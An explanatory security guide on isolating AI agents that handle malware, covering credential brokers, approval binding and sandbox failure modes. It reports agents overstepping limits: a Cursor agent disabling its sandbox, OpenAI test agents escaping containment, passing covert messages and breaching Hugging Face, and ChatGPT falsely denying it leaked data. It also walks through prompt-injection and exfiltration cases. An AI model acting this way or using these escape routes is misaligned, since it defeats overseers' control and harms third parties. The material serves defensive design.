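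The flaw affected 13 services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, and Endor Labs rated its severity at 8.2 out of 10. It first appeared in version 0.43.0, which introduced the approval step as a protection. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test key, and PCQuest notes that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. However, the poor logging would make past thefts hard to find. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises developers to replace their keys if they detect anything suspicious.

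Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on the day of the disclosure. The broker now enforces the approved destinations, separately for API keys and for logins through a sign-in page, and treats an approval with no destinations as missing. IT之家's description of the fix does not mention tying approvals to one version of a kit, so controlling updates is still worthwhile. Users can pin a kit to an exact version of its source, which prevents any change until somebody chooses to accept one. Docker's release notes also describe signatures for kits, which confirm who published an update but are little help if the publisher turns hostile.

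Kennedy had earlier found that the same product's file-copying command could reach outside the approved folders, including to cloud credentials and login keys on the host. Docker finished fixing this flaw on 3 November. Both flaws were in channels that Docker had built around the virtual machine for convenience, which matches Anthropic's experience with its own components.

### Misusing a key that the agent cannot see

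Even a broker that makes every check cannot detect why an agent sends a request. If the broker's rules let the agent change a repository, a misled agent can put harmful code there without seeing the token. The agent in the Karakun case emptied two main branches with the ordinary access its task required.

Docker Sandboxes can let programs in a sandbox use the developer's login keys without being able to copy them. It forwards their requests to the developer's SSH agent, a helper program (unrelated to AI agents) that keeps the keys and signs messages with them. OpenSSH's monitor used the same idea, but it checked that each request was allowed at that stage of the login. A sample with access to a forwarded SSH agent could sign code changes in the developer's name, or log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules permit. The team should turn forwarding off for any sandbox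 that handles samples.

A service's replies can also expose credentials to the agent. If a request asks a service to create a new access key, the reply contains that key, and the agent can then use it without the broker. Some Docker kits can let a real sign-in token through to the sandbox. The broker should refuse requests that create keys, add users or change permissions, and remove any credentials from replies.

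Misuse through a broker is still easier to limit than theft of the key. The attacker can act only while the sandbox is connected, the broker can cap the number of requests or the money spent, and the team can cut off access without replacing the key. In the meantime, the attacker can do whatever the broker's rules allow, so the team should write those rules as if the sample's author will choose every request. By that standard, the sandboxes that read and run samples get no connection to the broker. The preparing agent can have read access to a few named repositories if its task needs it, but the credentials for applying changes stay with the apply system.

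Shared services need the same caution because, as GitLab warns, an agent that takes over a service on its allowlist gains that service's connections. A package server may also hold credentials, so the team should decide what the server can reach before letting a sandbox contact it.

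## How does a proposed change reach production?

The preparing agent's work ends with a proposal. For the date-formatting package, this is a patch that pins version 3.1.4. In other cases it may be a detection rule, which tells security software what to look for, or a blocklist entry, which blocks one file or address across the company. A proposal takes effect only when a system with apply permission applies it, and that system should treat the proposal as untrusted input.

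The caution is necessary because the agent may have read hostile text, and the programs that use its output tend to accept it without checking. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GitHub Actions, a service that runs lists of jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a project. An agent read newly reported issues and chose labels for them, and a script then applied the labels with its own permissions. Anyone who could write an issue could influence the agent's choice, and so what the script did.

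The researchers' tool searched 13,392 workflows that use AI and flagged 519 places where outside text could steer an agent or a later script. The researchers confirmed that 496 of these were exploitable. At most 4% of the workflows contain one of the confirmed places, though the tool may have missed others.

### From the agent's sandbox to a live system

| Step | What happens | Attack it stops | What can still get through |
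|---|---|---|---|
| Write | The agent edits a working copy in its sandbox | A misled agent changes the real code directly | A harmful edit to the copy |
| Export | A program saves the edits as a patch and deletes the sandbox | Programs or settings left in the sandbox affect later work | Anything in the patch itself |
| Check | An ordinary program applies fixed rules on files, size, new dependencies and build files | The patch changes things outside the task | Harmful code in permitted files |
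| Test | A fresh sandbox without secrets runs the tests | The changed code steals credentials, or the agent fakes a result | Harmful code that passes the tests |
| Review | A person reads the patch and the results | The agent disguises a weakness as a fix | Whatever the reviewer overlooks |
| Bind | The reviewer signs a hash of the exact content | Somebody swaps the patch after approval | A bad patch that the reviewer approved |
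| Apply | The apply system uses its own credential | The agent steals or misuses the credential | A flaw in the apply system |
| Reverse | The team restores the previous version | A harmful change stays in effect | Damage done in the meantime |

The fixed rules depend on the kind of change. A blocklist entry for a file should contain only a hash, so a program can reject anything of the wrong length or with the wrong characters. A sample could still mislead the agent into submitting the hash of a file that the company needs, so the program should also compare the entry with the files in use on the company's machines. A detection rule must match the sample without matching anything in a large collection of ordinary files.

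### GitHub's safe outputs

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside GitHub Actions, follows much of this path. Its designers assume, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. Their main answer is a feature called safe outputs, which GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes as separating requests for an action from their execution. Suppose the agent wants to open a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review before anyone merges it into the project. GitHub's *Security Architecture* sets out the stages:

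1. The agent job reads the project with read-only permissions. It runs in a container behind a firewall, and a separate proxy holds the key for the model.
2. When the agent asks to open a pull request, the system stores the request instead of acting on it. It also saves the agent's edits as a patch.
3. A detection job gives the patch, the stored request and the original task to a second agent, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. This job has no write permission and returns only a pass or a fail.
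4. After a pass, another job with write permission applies the patch to a new branch and opens the pull request.

If the detection job crashes, no proposed change goes through. The pull request is a draft by default, and the agent cannot change that setting. The automated part ends there, and a person still has to merge the pull request.

The fixed rules in GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* let an agent open one pull request per run by default, with at most 100 files and 1,024 KB. The system refuses patches that alter dependency files, build workflows, agent instruction files or top-level hidden folders. The project's owner can also restrict patches to a list of files.

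These defaults would block the fix for the date-formatting package, because pinning a version means editing a dependency file. The owner could instead have the system open an issue with instructions for applying the patch by hand. Or the owner could lift the protection and restrict the patch to the dependency files, but the apply system would then need another rule about what may change inside them.

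GitHub says the design offers no protection if the container system or kernel fails, or if someone assigns the wrong permissions. The proxy hides the model's key, but GitHub warns against relying on it to control which code in the agent's container can use that key. GitHub also advises separate review of any steps a team adds. The *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) was a working draft on 1 October 2026, so its details may change.

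A companion feature limits what the agent reads. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the system can hide items based on their author's relationship to the project and how the items have been vetted. This does not help an agent that must read a hostile sample, but it could keep strangers' comments away from the agent that prepares the change.

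### When a proposal can run code

Many projects have a build system, which compiles and tests every proposed change and may also release the finished software. The build system has to run a change to test it, so an agent that is only allowed to propose changes can still get code to run on a machine that may hold credentials.

Goel tested this with an agent that could write files and start a build pipeline. The pipeline's scripts exposed secrets in all ten unprotected runs and in none of the ten runs with a policy check. The agent finished its task in every run. Ten clean runs are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28% (95% Wilson interval). An attacker who knew the policy could also write scripts to get past it.

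Giving the test job no secrets is safer, because then nobody has to recognise a bad script. But secrets can get in unnoticed. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents that review strangers' pull requests, using real workflows in temporary projects. The standard step that copies a project's code onto the build machine also left an access token there. A one-line change stops it from leaving the token, and this reduced successful attacks from nine out of nine to six without affecting any of five ordinary review tasks.

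A team can also separate proposing a change from starting a build. GitHub's *Triggering CI* says that pull requests from its agentic workflows do not start builds by default. An owner can restore automatic builds by supplying a stronger token, but the agent can then get its code run by opening a pull request.

Since June 2026, a user with write access has been able to approve builds for bot-created pull requests, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026). Before that, the project's tests could not run on these pull requests, and people sometimes merged them untested by accident. The person who approves a build should first read the patch, including any changes to the tests, because the build will run that code with whatever access it has.

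### How a read-only agent exposed Cline's publishing keys

In December 2025, Cline, which makes a programming agent, added a workflow in which Claude sorted incoming issues. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Claude had read-only access to the code and could write only to issues. But any GitHub user could open an issue, and Claude could run commands on the build machine.

The boundary between Cline's issue-sorting workflow and its nightly release workflow failed because they shared a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time. The release workflow held the credentials for publishing Cline's software. An attacker who misled Claude could put files in the cache that the release workflow would later use, and so reach those credentials. According to *Clinejection*, by Adnan Khan, the researcher who found the flaw, the nightly credentials had the same access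 as the production ones.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until he published it on 9 February. The company removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. For npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line program, staff deleted the wrong token. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of the program that also installed OpenClaw on users' machines. It stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of 4,000 downloads. Rizwan says the version contained no malicious code and that nobody took user data.

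Cline has since stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It has also replaced the long-lived npm token with a separate proof of identity for each release, which links the published version to an exact version of the source code.

The unauthorised version differed from the real one only in package.json, where somebody had changed the version number and added one line that ran during installation. A rule that checks only which files a patch touches would let a similar line into the fix for the date-formatting package, because package.json is one of the permitted dependency files. The apply system should compare the file before and after the patch, and allow changes only to the package's version and hash.

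The case also shows that a reversal can be incomplete. Cline published a corrected version, but users had to uninstall OpenClaw themselves. Deleting the token appeared to have worked because npm's management page listed no active tokens. Cline now tests the old credential to confirm that it no longer works. A team should rehearse its reversals in the same way, by restoring the previous version on a test system and checking that the change is gone.

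### Binding an approval to the exact change

An approval is worth little if somebody can alter the patch afterwards. The team can prevent this by tying the approval to a hash:

1. The review system puts together the patch, the version of the code it applies to and the name of the project, and computes a hash of all three.
2. The reviewer reads the change and signs the hash with a key that no agent can reach.
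3. The apply system computes the hash again from what it is about to apply, and checks the signature.
4. If anything differs, even by one character, the system refuses and the change needs a new review.

The hash should include the version of the code because the same patch can have different effects on different versions. If other people have changed the project since the agent started, GitHub's write job tries to combine the patch with the newer code. The reviewer then sees the combined result in the pull request, but the agent tested the patch on the older code. The team should rerun the tests on the combined code and approve that version.

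GitHub uses a similar check for an agent's instructions. Its *Frontmatter Reference* describes an option that makes a hash cover the workflow's whole text, so any edit invalidates the hash. Isbarov and colleagues cite an attack that hid instructions for coding assistants in invisible characters. A reviewer could unknowingly approve such instructions, and the signature would then protect them, so the review system should display or reject invisible characters.

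### How much is human approval worth?

Careful and careless users could both produce the 93% approval rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's permission prompts. Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user who refuses those five and 65 others that seem unnecessary approves 93%. So does a user who refuses 70 requests at random, but that user lets through four or five of the harmful ones. The decline in users' attention is stronger evidence of a problem, although Anthropic gives no figure for it.

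Anthropic put Claude Code's commands in a sandbox that blocks the network by default and allows writing only in the project's folder. Commands inside those limits no longer needed permission, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, a safeguard that works only while somebody is watching.

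Approving each step also gives an attacker several chances. If a reviewer wrongly approves a harmful request with probability m, and the attacker can make k separate requests, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − (1 − m)^k

With m = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 65%. The formula assumes that the reviewer judges each request independently and that a refusal doesn't end the job. A team can improve the odds by stopping the agent after the first suspicious request.

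The reviewer makes one decision about the finished change, after seeing everything that will take effect and the test results. The change hasn't taken effect yet, so the reviewer has time to ask a colleague. No one reviews the agent's individual steps, which is acceptable only because the sandbox limits what those steps can do. A step that affects the outside world immediately, such as running malware with a live network connection, still needs its own approval.

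One decision is better than many only if the reviewer can read the whole change. At 40 characters a line, GitHub's default patch limit of 1,024 KB allows about 26,000 lines, too many to read closely. The team should set the limit to suit the task. Pinning one package might change two files and a few dozen lines, so a longer patch could be refused before anyone reviews it.

### Can another model do the reviewing?

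Automated reviewers are already common. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 GitHub workflow files that referred to Anthropic's tool for running Claude in build workflows. The tool can review pull requests.

In one test, a pull request added security code with a known weakness, along with an instruction file that told AI reviewers to leave such code to another team. Claude loaded the file as if the project's owner had written it and did not report the weakness, though it did when the file was absent. The attack worked in all five runs on each of GitHub, GitLab and Hugging Face. When the researchers put the instruction in the pull request's description instead, the attack failed every time on GitHub and GitLab and worked once in five runs on Hugging Face.

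Both attacks that used instruction files failed against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 but succeeded against the seven other models tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, each attack had only five runs, and the attackers did not adapt their attacks to the two models that resisted them.

Taking away the reviewer's power to merge stopped automatic merging, but all four attacks on the reviewer's judgement still produced a misleading review, which a busy person might rely on. The team should load the reviewer's instructions from the approved version of the project, never from the change under review. GitHub's ban on agents editing instruction files helps with changes from its own agents. For changes from outside, GitHub's *Security Best Practices* says its agentic workflows by default ignore pull requests from other people's copies of a project.

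GitHub's *Threat Detection* says that the detection job uses the same AI engine as the main agent by default, so text that misled the agent may also mislead the detection job. The owner can choose a different engine and add ordinary scanners that look for secrets or known dangerous patterns.

An automated reviewer should be able to stop a change but not approve one. If hostile text misleads it into passing a bad patch, a person still has to read that patch. If it wrongly blocks a good fix, the fix has to wait, and the delay can do harm when malware is spreading. For urgent cases, the team could let an ordinary program make one narrow kind of change without human approval, such as blocking a single file hash that matches no file in use at the company. The block should expire after a day unless somebody confirms it.

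## Where do sandboxes fail?

The checks on a proposed change are reliable only if the sandboxes kept the sample away from the company's code and the systems around it. Sandboxes can fail in six ways. A program may exploit the kernel or hypervisor that isolates it, or use privileges that somebody gave its container by mistake. It may send data out through a destination on the allowlist or through DNS queries. A program outside the sandbox may act on a file from inside it, and something left over from one task may affect the next. Most of these failures don't require a flaw in the kernel or hypervisor.

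### Flaws in the kernel, the runtime or the hypervisor

A program can take over a container's host through a flaw in the shared kernel or in the runtime, the software that starts and manages containers. It can take over a virtual machine's host through a flaw in the hypervisor.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that runs code in a sandbox, had a runtime flaw of this kind. HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*, a Japanese report on a briefing by the security company Rubrik, says that instructions hidden in a document could lead Copilot to break out of the sandbox. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine it ran on did, so an attacker could question the victim's Copilot directly after the escape. The escape would have been far less useful if that machine had also been offline. Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026,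 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in April.

Language models can now carry out many known escapes themselves. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 containers with deliberately added weaknesses. The best models tested reliably escaped through common misconfigurations but never solved the two hardest levels. Within about two months of the benchmark's release in March 2026, the researchers, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, found that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved every task at least once in five attempts.

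The newer models could process 40 times as much text per attempt, so the improvement does not come from the models alone. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts ended with the sandbox crashing, which would probably attract attention in a real system. The benchmark contains only known weaknesses and leaves out hypervisor escapes, so it does not measure how often a model could escape a patched, carefully configured virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

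Hypervisors have flaws as well. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* reported that agents testing OpenAI's own defences had found ways to escape virtual machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, OpenAI gave these agents its source code, configuration details and notes on possible weaknesses, and the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. Few malware authors have such advantages, but a team should still patch its hypervisor quickly, remove simulated devices it doesn't need, and assume that some sample will eventually reach the host.

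### Excessive privileges

A sandbox can fail even when the kernel and the container software have no flaws, if someone gives the container extra privileges to make a tool work. These might include write access to a host folder or permission to control Docker. A program that controls Docker can start other containers with fewer restrictions, which usually amounts to control of the host.

Marchand and colleagues describe a case from OpenAI's 2024 documentation for its model o1. During a security exercise, the model found Docker's control interface exposed on the host and used it to start containers and read protected files. The fix is to close the interface and start each container with no special privileges, adding a privilege only when a task fails without it.

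Even specialists miss ways out of a sandbox. While building SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues found four escape routes they had not intended. Two used default login credentials on the virtual machine around the container. The researchers disabled password logins, replaced the default keys and removed kernel features that the tasks did not need.

A sandbox can also have a network connection that its operators believe they have removed. On 29 July 2026, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about an exercise in which a misconfiguration gave the models internet access, although they had been told they were offline. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and the model broke into the real website, mistaking it for part of the exercise.

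Letting an agent turn off its own sandbox is particularly dangerous. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes Forever Security's test of the coding assistant Cursor. A web page contained a hidden command, which the agent asked the user to approve. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October. For malware work, the setting that turns off the sandbox should be on a system that the agent cannot reach.

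### Approved destinations that do more than intended

An allowlist usually names domains, but one domain can offer many functions. Claude Cowork's allowlist had to include api.anthropic.com, which Anthropic's products use to reach the company's models. That domain also accepts file uploads, and it accepted them for any Anthropic account.

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how data could leave a sandbox through an allowed destination. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account. The network proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist. Anthropic said that the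 data was exfiltrated even though the sandbox worked perfectly.

Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine did not help, because the attacker had supplied a different credential. Blocking unfamiliar domains did not help either. Claude had to read the user's files to do its job, and the proxy did not restrict whose account could receive them.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from another address. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish a request from Cowork from one from any other program.

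Running the proxy inside the virtual machine is less suitable for malware, because a sample that takes over the machine could interfere with the proxy. The team should run it on the host instead, where it can still identify which machine sent each request. An allowlisted service should also expose only the functions the task needs.

Anthropic lists the leak among the risks it missed, but PromptArmor says the underlying weakness was known and unresolved before Cowork's release. Both agree on which boundary failed.

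Anthropic now considers an allowlist entry a "capability grant". Approving a domain gives code in the sandbox access to every function the service offers, including ones nobody considered and ones added later. For example, a package server may accept uploads as well as downloads, and a code-hosting site may let a program publish text.

A permitted service may also be able to contact other addresses. OpenAI's testing agents found ways to make internal services fetch outside addresses for them. In one test, the agent started with control of the host. It reached a blocked part of the metrics service by reusing a connection the firewall had already approved, then made the service fetch an address the agent chose. Before allowing a new destination, a team should list what a program can read, write and publish there, whose account it can use, and where the service itself can connect.

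### Why a team's own components are often the weakest

Anthropic had written the failed proxy itself. It says such components are weak because they have had very little testing, whereas widely used tools have survived years of attacks by capable opponents. Before launching code execution in its chat product, the company had therefore focused its security review on the newer parts it had built around gVisor. The broker flaw in Docker Sandboxes fits the same pattern.

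Anthropic is generalising mainly from its own incidents, and outside researchers may be more likely to examine a product's new parts. Established software can contain serious flaws too. OpenAI's testing agents found a critical one in Brotli, Google's widely used compression library, and the Copilot escape began in the container runtime of Microsoft's cloud. Models that search code cheaply may also reduce the advantage that older tools get from longer testing.

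A small team is unlikely to write a safer hypervisor than the existing ones, and it can usually get a fix for an established tool from the tool's maintainers. It has to find and fix the flaws in its own converter, proxy or apply system itself, so it should build as few of these components as possible and spend most of its review time on the ones it does build.

### Name lookups that carry data

Before a program connects to a website, it usually sends the site's name to a resolver, which returns a numerical address. If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it forwards the query, which may reach a server run by the domain's owner. The owner can then see the name in the query. A program can therefore send data out by hiding it in a name, without opening an ordinary connection, and a short key can fit into a single lookup.

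Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel in the Code* (2026) describes a data leak from the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. The sandbox blocked direct internet connections but allowed domain name lookups, through which the data leaked. In a demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results to a customised version of ChatGPT acting as a doctor, and the patient's name and the model's medical assessment reached the researchers' server. ChatGPT confidently denied sending the data anywhere when the user asked.

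Replies to lookups can carry data too, so the researchers sent commands into the sandbox and received the results. These commands bypassed the model's safety checks. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says there was no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw.

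NVIDIA recommends that sandboxes use only designated, trusted resolvers. This stops a program from using an attacker's resolver, but a trusted resolver can still forward a lookup that contains stolen data. In the ChatGPT case, the data travelled through legitimate resolvers. It is safer to give the sandbox no working resolver and have a proxy outside the sandbox look up only the exact names on the allowlist. On a detonation machine with a simulated network, the team's own server should answer every lookup without forwarding any.

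The rule needs checking after each change to the network. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a misconfigured resolver to get limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models, then resumed on 1 October without live internet access. It plans to keep that restriction until better safeguards justify wider access. OpenAI's later tests found other misconfigurations that let through requests its lookup and firewall controls should have blocked.

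Other supporting traffic can have the same weakness. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security company AIR found that agents in Vercel Sandbox could get data past the network allowlist through checks of digital certificates, which prove a server's identity. A team that wants no network connection therefore has to block or simulate lookups and certificate checks as well as ordinary web traffic.

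### Outside programs that act on files from the sandbox

A program on the host may open a file that came from a sandbox or a stranger and treat its contents as instructions. The program runs outside the sandbox, so it follows those instructions with the user's permissions.

Claude Code's flaw with project settings was of this kind, because Claude Code ran a command from a stranger's repository before asking the developer whether they trusted the folder. In the other two reports that Anthropic received, the program also processed something in the folder too early.

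Anthropic made Claude Code wait for the trust prompt in all three cases. It also advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its settings like a request from the internet. It gives the same advice for programs that accept connections from the user's own machine, which can seem safe because they are local.

OSV's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* describes another flaw, in which the sandbox did not protect the main settings file if that file was missing when Claude Code started. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and add commands that Claude Code would run with the host's privileges the next time it started. Holding the commands until the user accepted the trust prompt would not have solved this, since the user might already have trusted the project. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2.

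NVIDIA recommends blocking an agent from changing its own configuration files, even those in its working folder, and not letting the user approve exceptions. The block has to cover files that don't exist yet. A link inside an approved folder can point to a file outside it, so Anthropic advises finding out where a link leads before checking whether the program may use that location.

A trust prompt gives limited protection even when it appears at the right time. Forever Security tested the browsers built into five coding assistants and found that opening one local file could expose the rest of the disk in three of them: Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because users have to trust a project first, though Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed a day later. Forever's Gal Weizman told Help Net Security that everyone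 accepts the prompt because an assistant is unusable otherwise, so "that prompt provides zero protection to the user". Codex and VS Code were still unfixed on 29 October 2026.

Weizman's claim is too strong for a careful analyst who opens an unfamiliar project only to read it. But a malware analyst must open untrustworthy files, so the prompt offers no useful choice. The analyst should view these files inside the sandbox, or as plain text that no program outside the sandbox will interpret. The same danger is one reason to export only the patch from the preparing agent's sandbox.

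### State that survives from one task to the next

Deleting a sandbox removes only what was stored inside it. Shared caches, an agent's saved notes and files on a package server may remain, and a later task may trust them. An issue-sorting job exposed Cline's release keys through a shared cache, and Cline no longer uses that cache when publishing. OpenAI's agents exchanged information through an internal package server before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, according to the newsletter LobsterBlog.

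Text that persists between an agent's sessions creates a similar risk. Anthropic warns that a hostile instruction saved in memory, in a project's instruction file or in a scheduled agent's working folder will return each time the agent starts. The original sample may be gone by then. Anthropic expects agents will increasingly need a check for such instructions at startup.

An agent that writes free-text notes about one malware sample could carry instructions from the sample's author into the next analysis. Some memory is still useful, because recognising a technique from last month saves the team time. Instead of notes, an ordinary program can store a few fixed fields, such as the file's hash and the analyst's final verdict. Each new task should start from a clean snapshot and receive only the fields it needs. The team should also keep separate caches for jobs with different permissions,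 so that a job running a sample cannot leave files for one that holds a credential.

### Lampson's confinement problem

A program can leak data without a connection or a saved file. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asked how to run a borrowed program so that it can't pass a customer's data to anyone else. He pointed out that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike poor work, which shows in the program's output.

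Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- **Storage channels:** the program writes something that another program can read, either immediately or later.
- **Legitimate channels:** the program hides data in something it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services.
- **Covert channels:** the program signals through something not meant to carry information, such as how heavily it uses the computer.

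Covert channels are much harder to stop than ordinary connections. A firewall can refuse every connection by default because connections have to pass through it, but a covert channel can use any shared resource that one program affects and another can observe. Lampson said that the system would have to list and block every such channel, but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify them all in even a moderately complex system. Adding random noise doesn't solve the problem either, because the sender can repeat or encode the message so that it still gets through.

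Lampson proposed that the customer determine everything the program could otherwise vary. For example, if a program could signal by using the disk more or less often, the system might generate extra disk activity to hide the difference. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty". To close them, the system would have to make the time visible to a program depend only on that program's own activity, which may be impossible if its user can see a clock elsewhere.

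In OpenAI's tests in October 2026, two agents in separate microVMs exchanged secret messages without a network connection or a shared file. The agents shared a processor and its cache, a small store of recently used data. One changed what was in the cache, and the other detected the changes by measuring how long its own reads took. Tom's Hardware reports three other channels, based on storage delays, competition for processor time and a shared certificate cache.

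OpenAI had asked the agents to communicate, and in most of these tests it had either identified the channel or supplied a method. The tests therefore show that agents can communicate under favourable conditions, not that they would do so unprompted. Most of the channels were also slow and hard to use. A covert channel also needs a receiver, which a malware team can make much harder to arrange by detonating samples on a separate physical machine that hosts no internet-connected sandboxes.

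If a team cannot close a channel, Lampson suggests limiting how much it can carry. This works much better for large amounts of data than for a key. The time needed to send n bits through a channel that carries c bits per second is:

t = n / c

A key might be 256 bits long, while 100 megabytes of source code is 800 million bits.

| Speed of the channel | Time to send the key | Time to send the source code |
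|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits per second | About a quarter of a second | About 9 days |
| 1 bit per second | About 4 minutes | About 25 years |
| 1 bit per minute | About 4 hours | About 1,500 years |

A limit of one bit per second would keep most of the source code from leaking, but the whole key would still leak in just over four minutes. A ten-minute token of the same length would leak in the same time and then remain valid for more than five minutes. For the token to expire before it had fully leaked, the team would have to keep the combined rate of all channels, including undiscovered ones, below about 0.43 bits per second.

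The forms in the package example are a legitimate channel, like Lampson's bill. Each form can carry two bits in its four-option verdict and ten more in its ten yes-or-no answers, so sending a 256-bit key would take at least 22 forms. That limit helps, but an attacker who submits many samples could eventually send the whole key if it stayed the same and within reach. Keeping the key out of the sandbox prevents this, however fast the channel is.

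### Repairs and remaining risks

| Weakness | Repair | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the kernel, runtime or hypervisor | Patch quickly, use a virtual machine with few simulated devices, and keep secrets and internet access off the host | A flaw that the maintainers don't know about |
| Excessive privileges | Start with none, add only what the task needs, and keep the sandbox's off switch out of the agent's reach | A later configuration change that restores a privilege |
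| Approved destination with unintended functions | Restrict the account, operation and path, and stop the service from fetching other addresses | Misuse of a function that the task needs |
| Name lookups that carry data | Simulate every reply, or look up only exact names on the allowlist | Other supporting traffic, such as certificate checks |
| Outside program that acts on sandbox files | Ignore project settings, block changes to configuration files and export only the patch | A harmful patch that passes review |
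| State that survives a task | Start from a clean snapshot, separate the caches and save only fixed fields | A shared service that the team overlooked |
| Covert channel | Detonate samples on a separate physical machine and keep keys out of the sandbox | Slow leaks of any other secret in the sandbox |

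## What did the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face show?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the most its models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with more safeguards.

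The agents were looking for the test's solutions, which they inferred Hugging Face might host. Two separations failed. OpenAI's sandboxes shared a package server that could reach the internet, and Hugging Face opened strangers' datasets on production machines with access to production credentials. A team that runs suspicious packages depends on the same two separations.

### The package server at OpenAI

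OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the test environment. Each run had its own container with no direct internet connection. Agents sometimes needed to install packages, so the containers could contact Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory fetched packages from public registries and kept copies. OpenAI chose this arrangement partly to reduce direct contact with the outside.

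The server was connected to both the sandboxes and the internet. So an agent had internet access if it could make the server fetch an address the agent chose, whatever the network rules of its own container. Agents first did this on 26 May.

The containers were also less separate from each other than they appeared, because many used the same Artifactory credential. It allowed agents to store files on the server as well as download packages. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. Without exploiting any flaw, agents on unrelated tasks came to use the server as a message board to exchange methods and credentials.

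| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet through the package server |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the agents' activity, but the run continues |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over the server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt server |
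| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the new server |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises that its own agents were probably involved |

### Why the first repair left the route open

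On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the functions that had let agents become administrators. It also restricted the kinds of request agents could send. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed, but less than two days after the server came online, an agent used it to open a public bug-tracking page.

The repair dealt mainly with how agents had become administrators, but they didn't need administrator access to reach the internet. They had been reaching outside addresses through the server for a month before they controlled it. The new server still accepted requests from the sandboxes and fetched material from the internet, so agents needed only another flaw in the software between the sandboxes and the internet. The message board came back the same day because agents could still create folders without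 logging in and put their messages in the folder names.

Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes later credited OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities in Artifactory. Patching would have contained the agents only if OpenAI had found each flaw before the agents did. Disconnecting the Artifactory server from either the sandboxes or the internet would have closed the route however many flaws remained.

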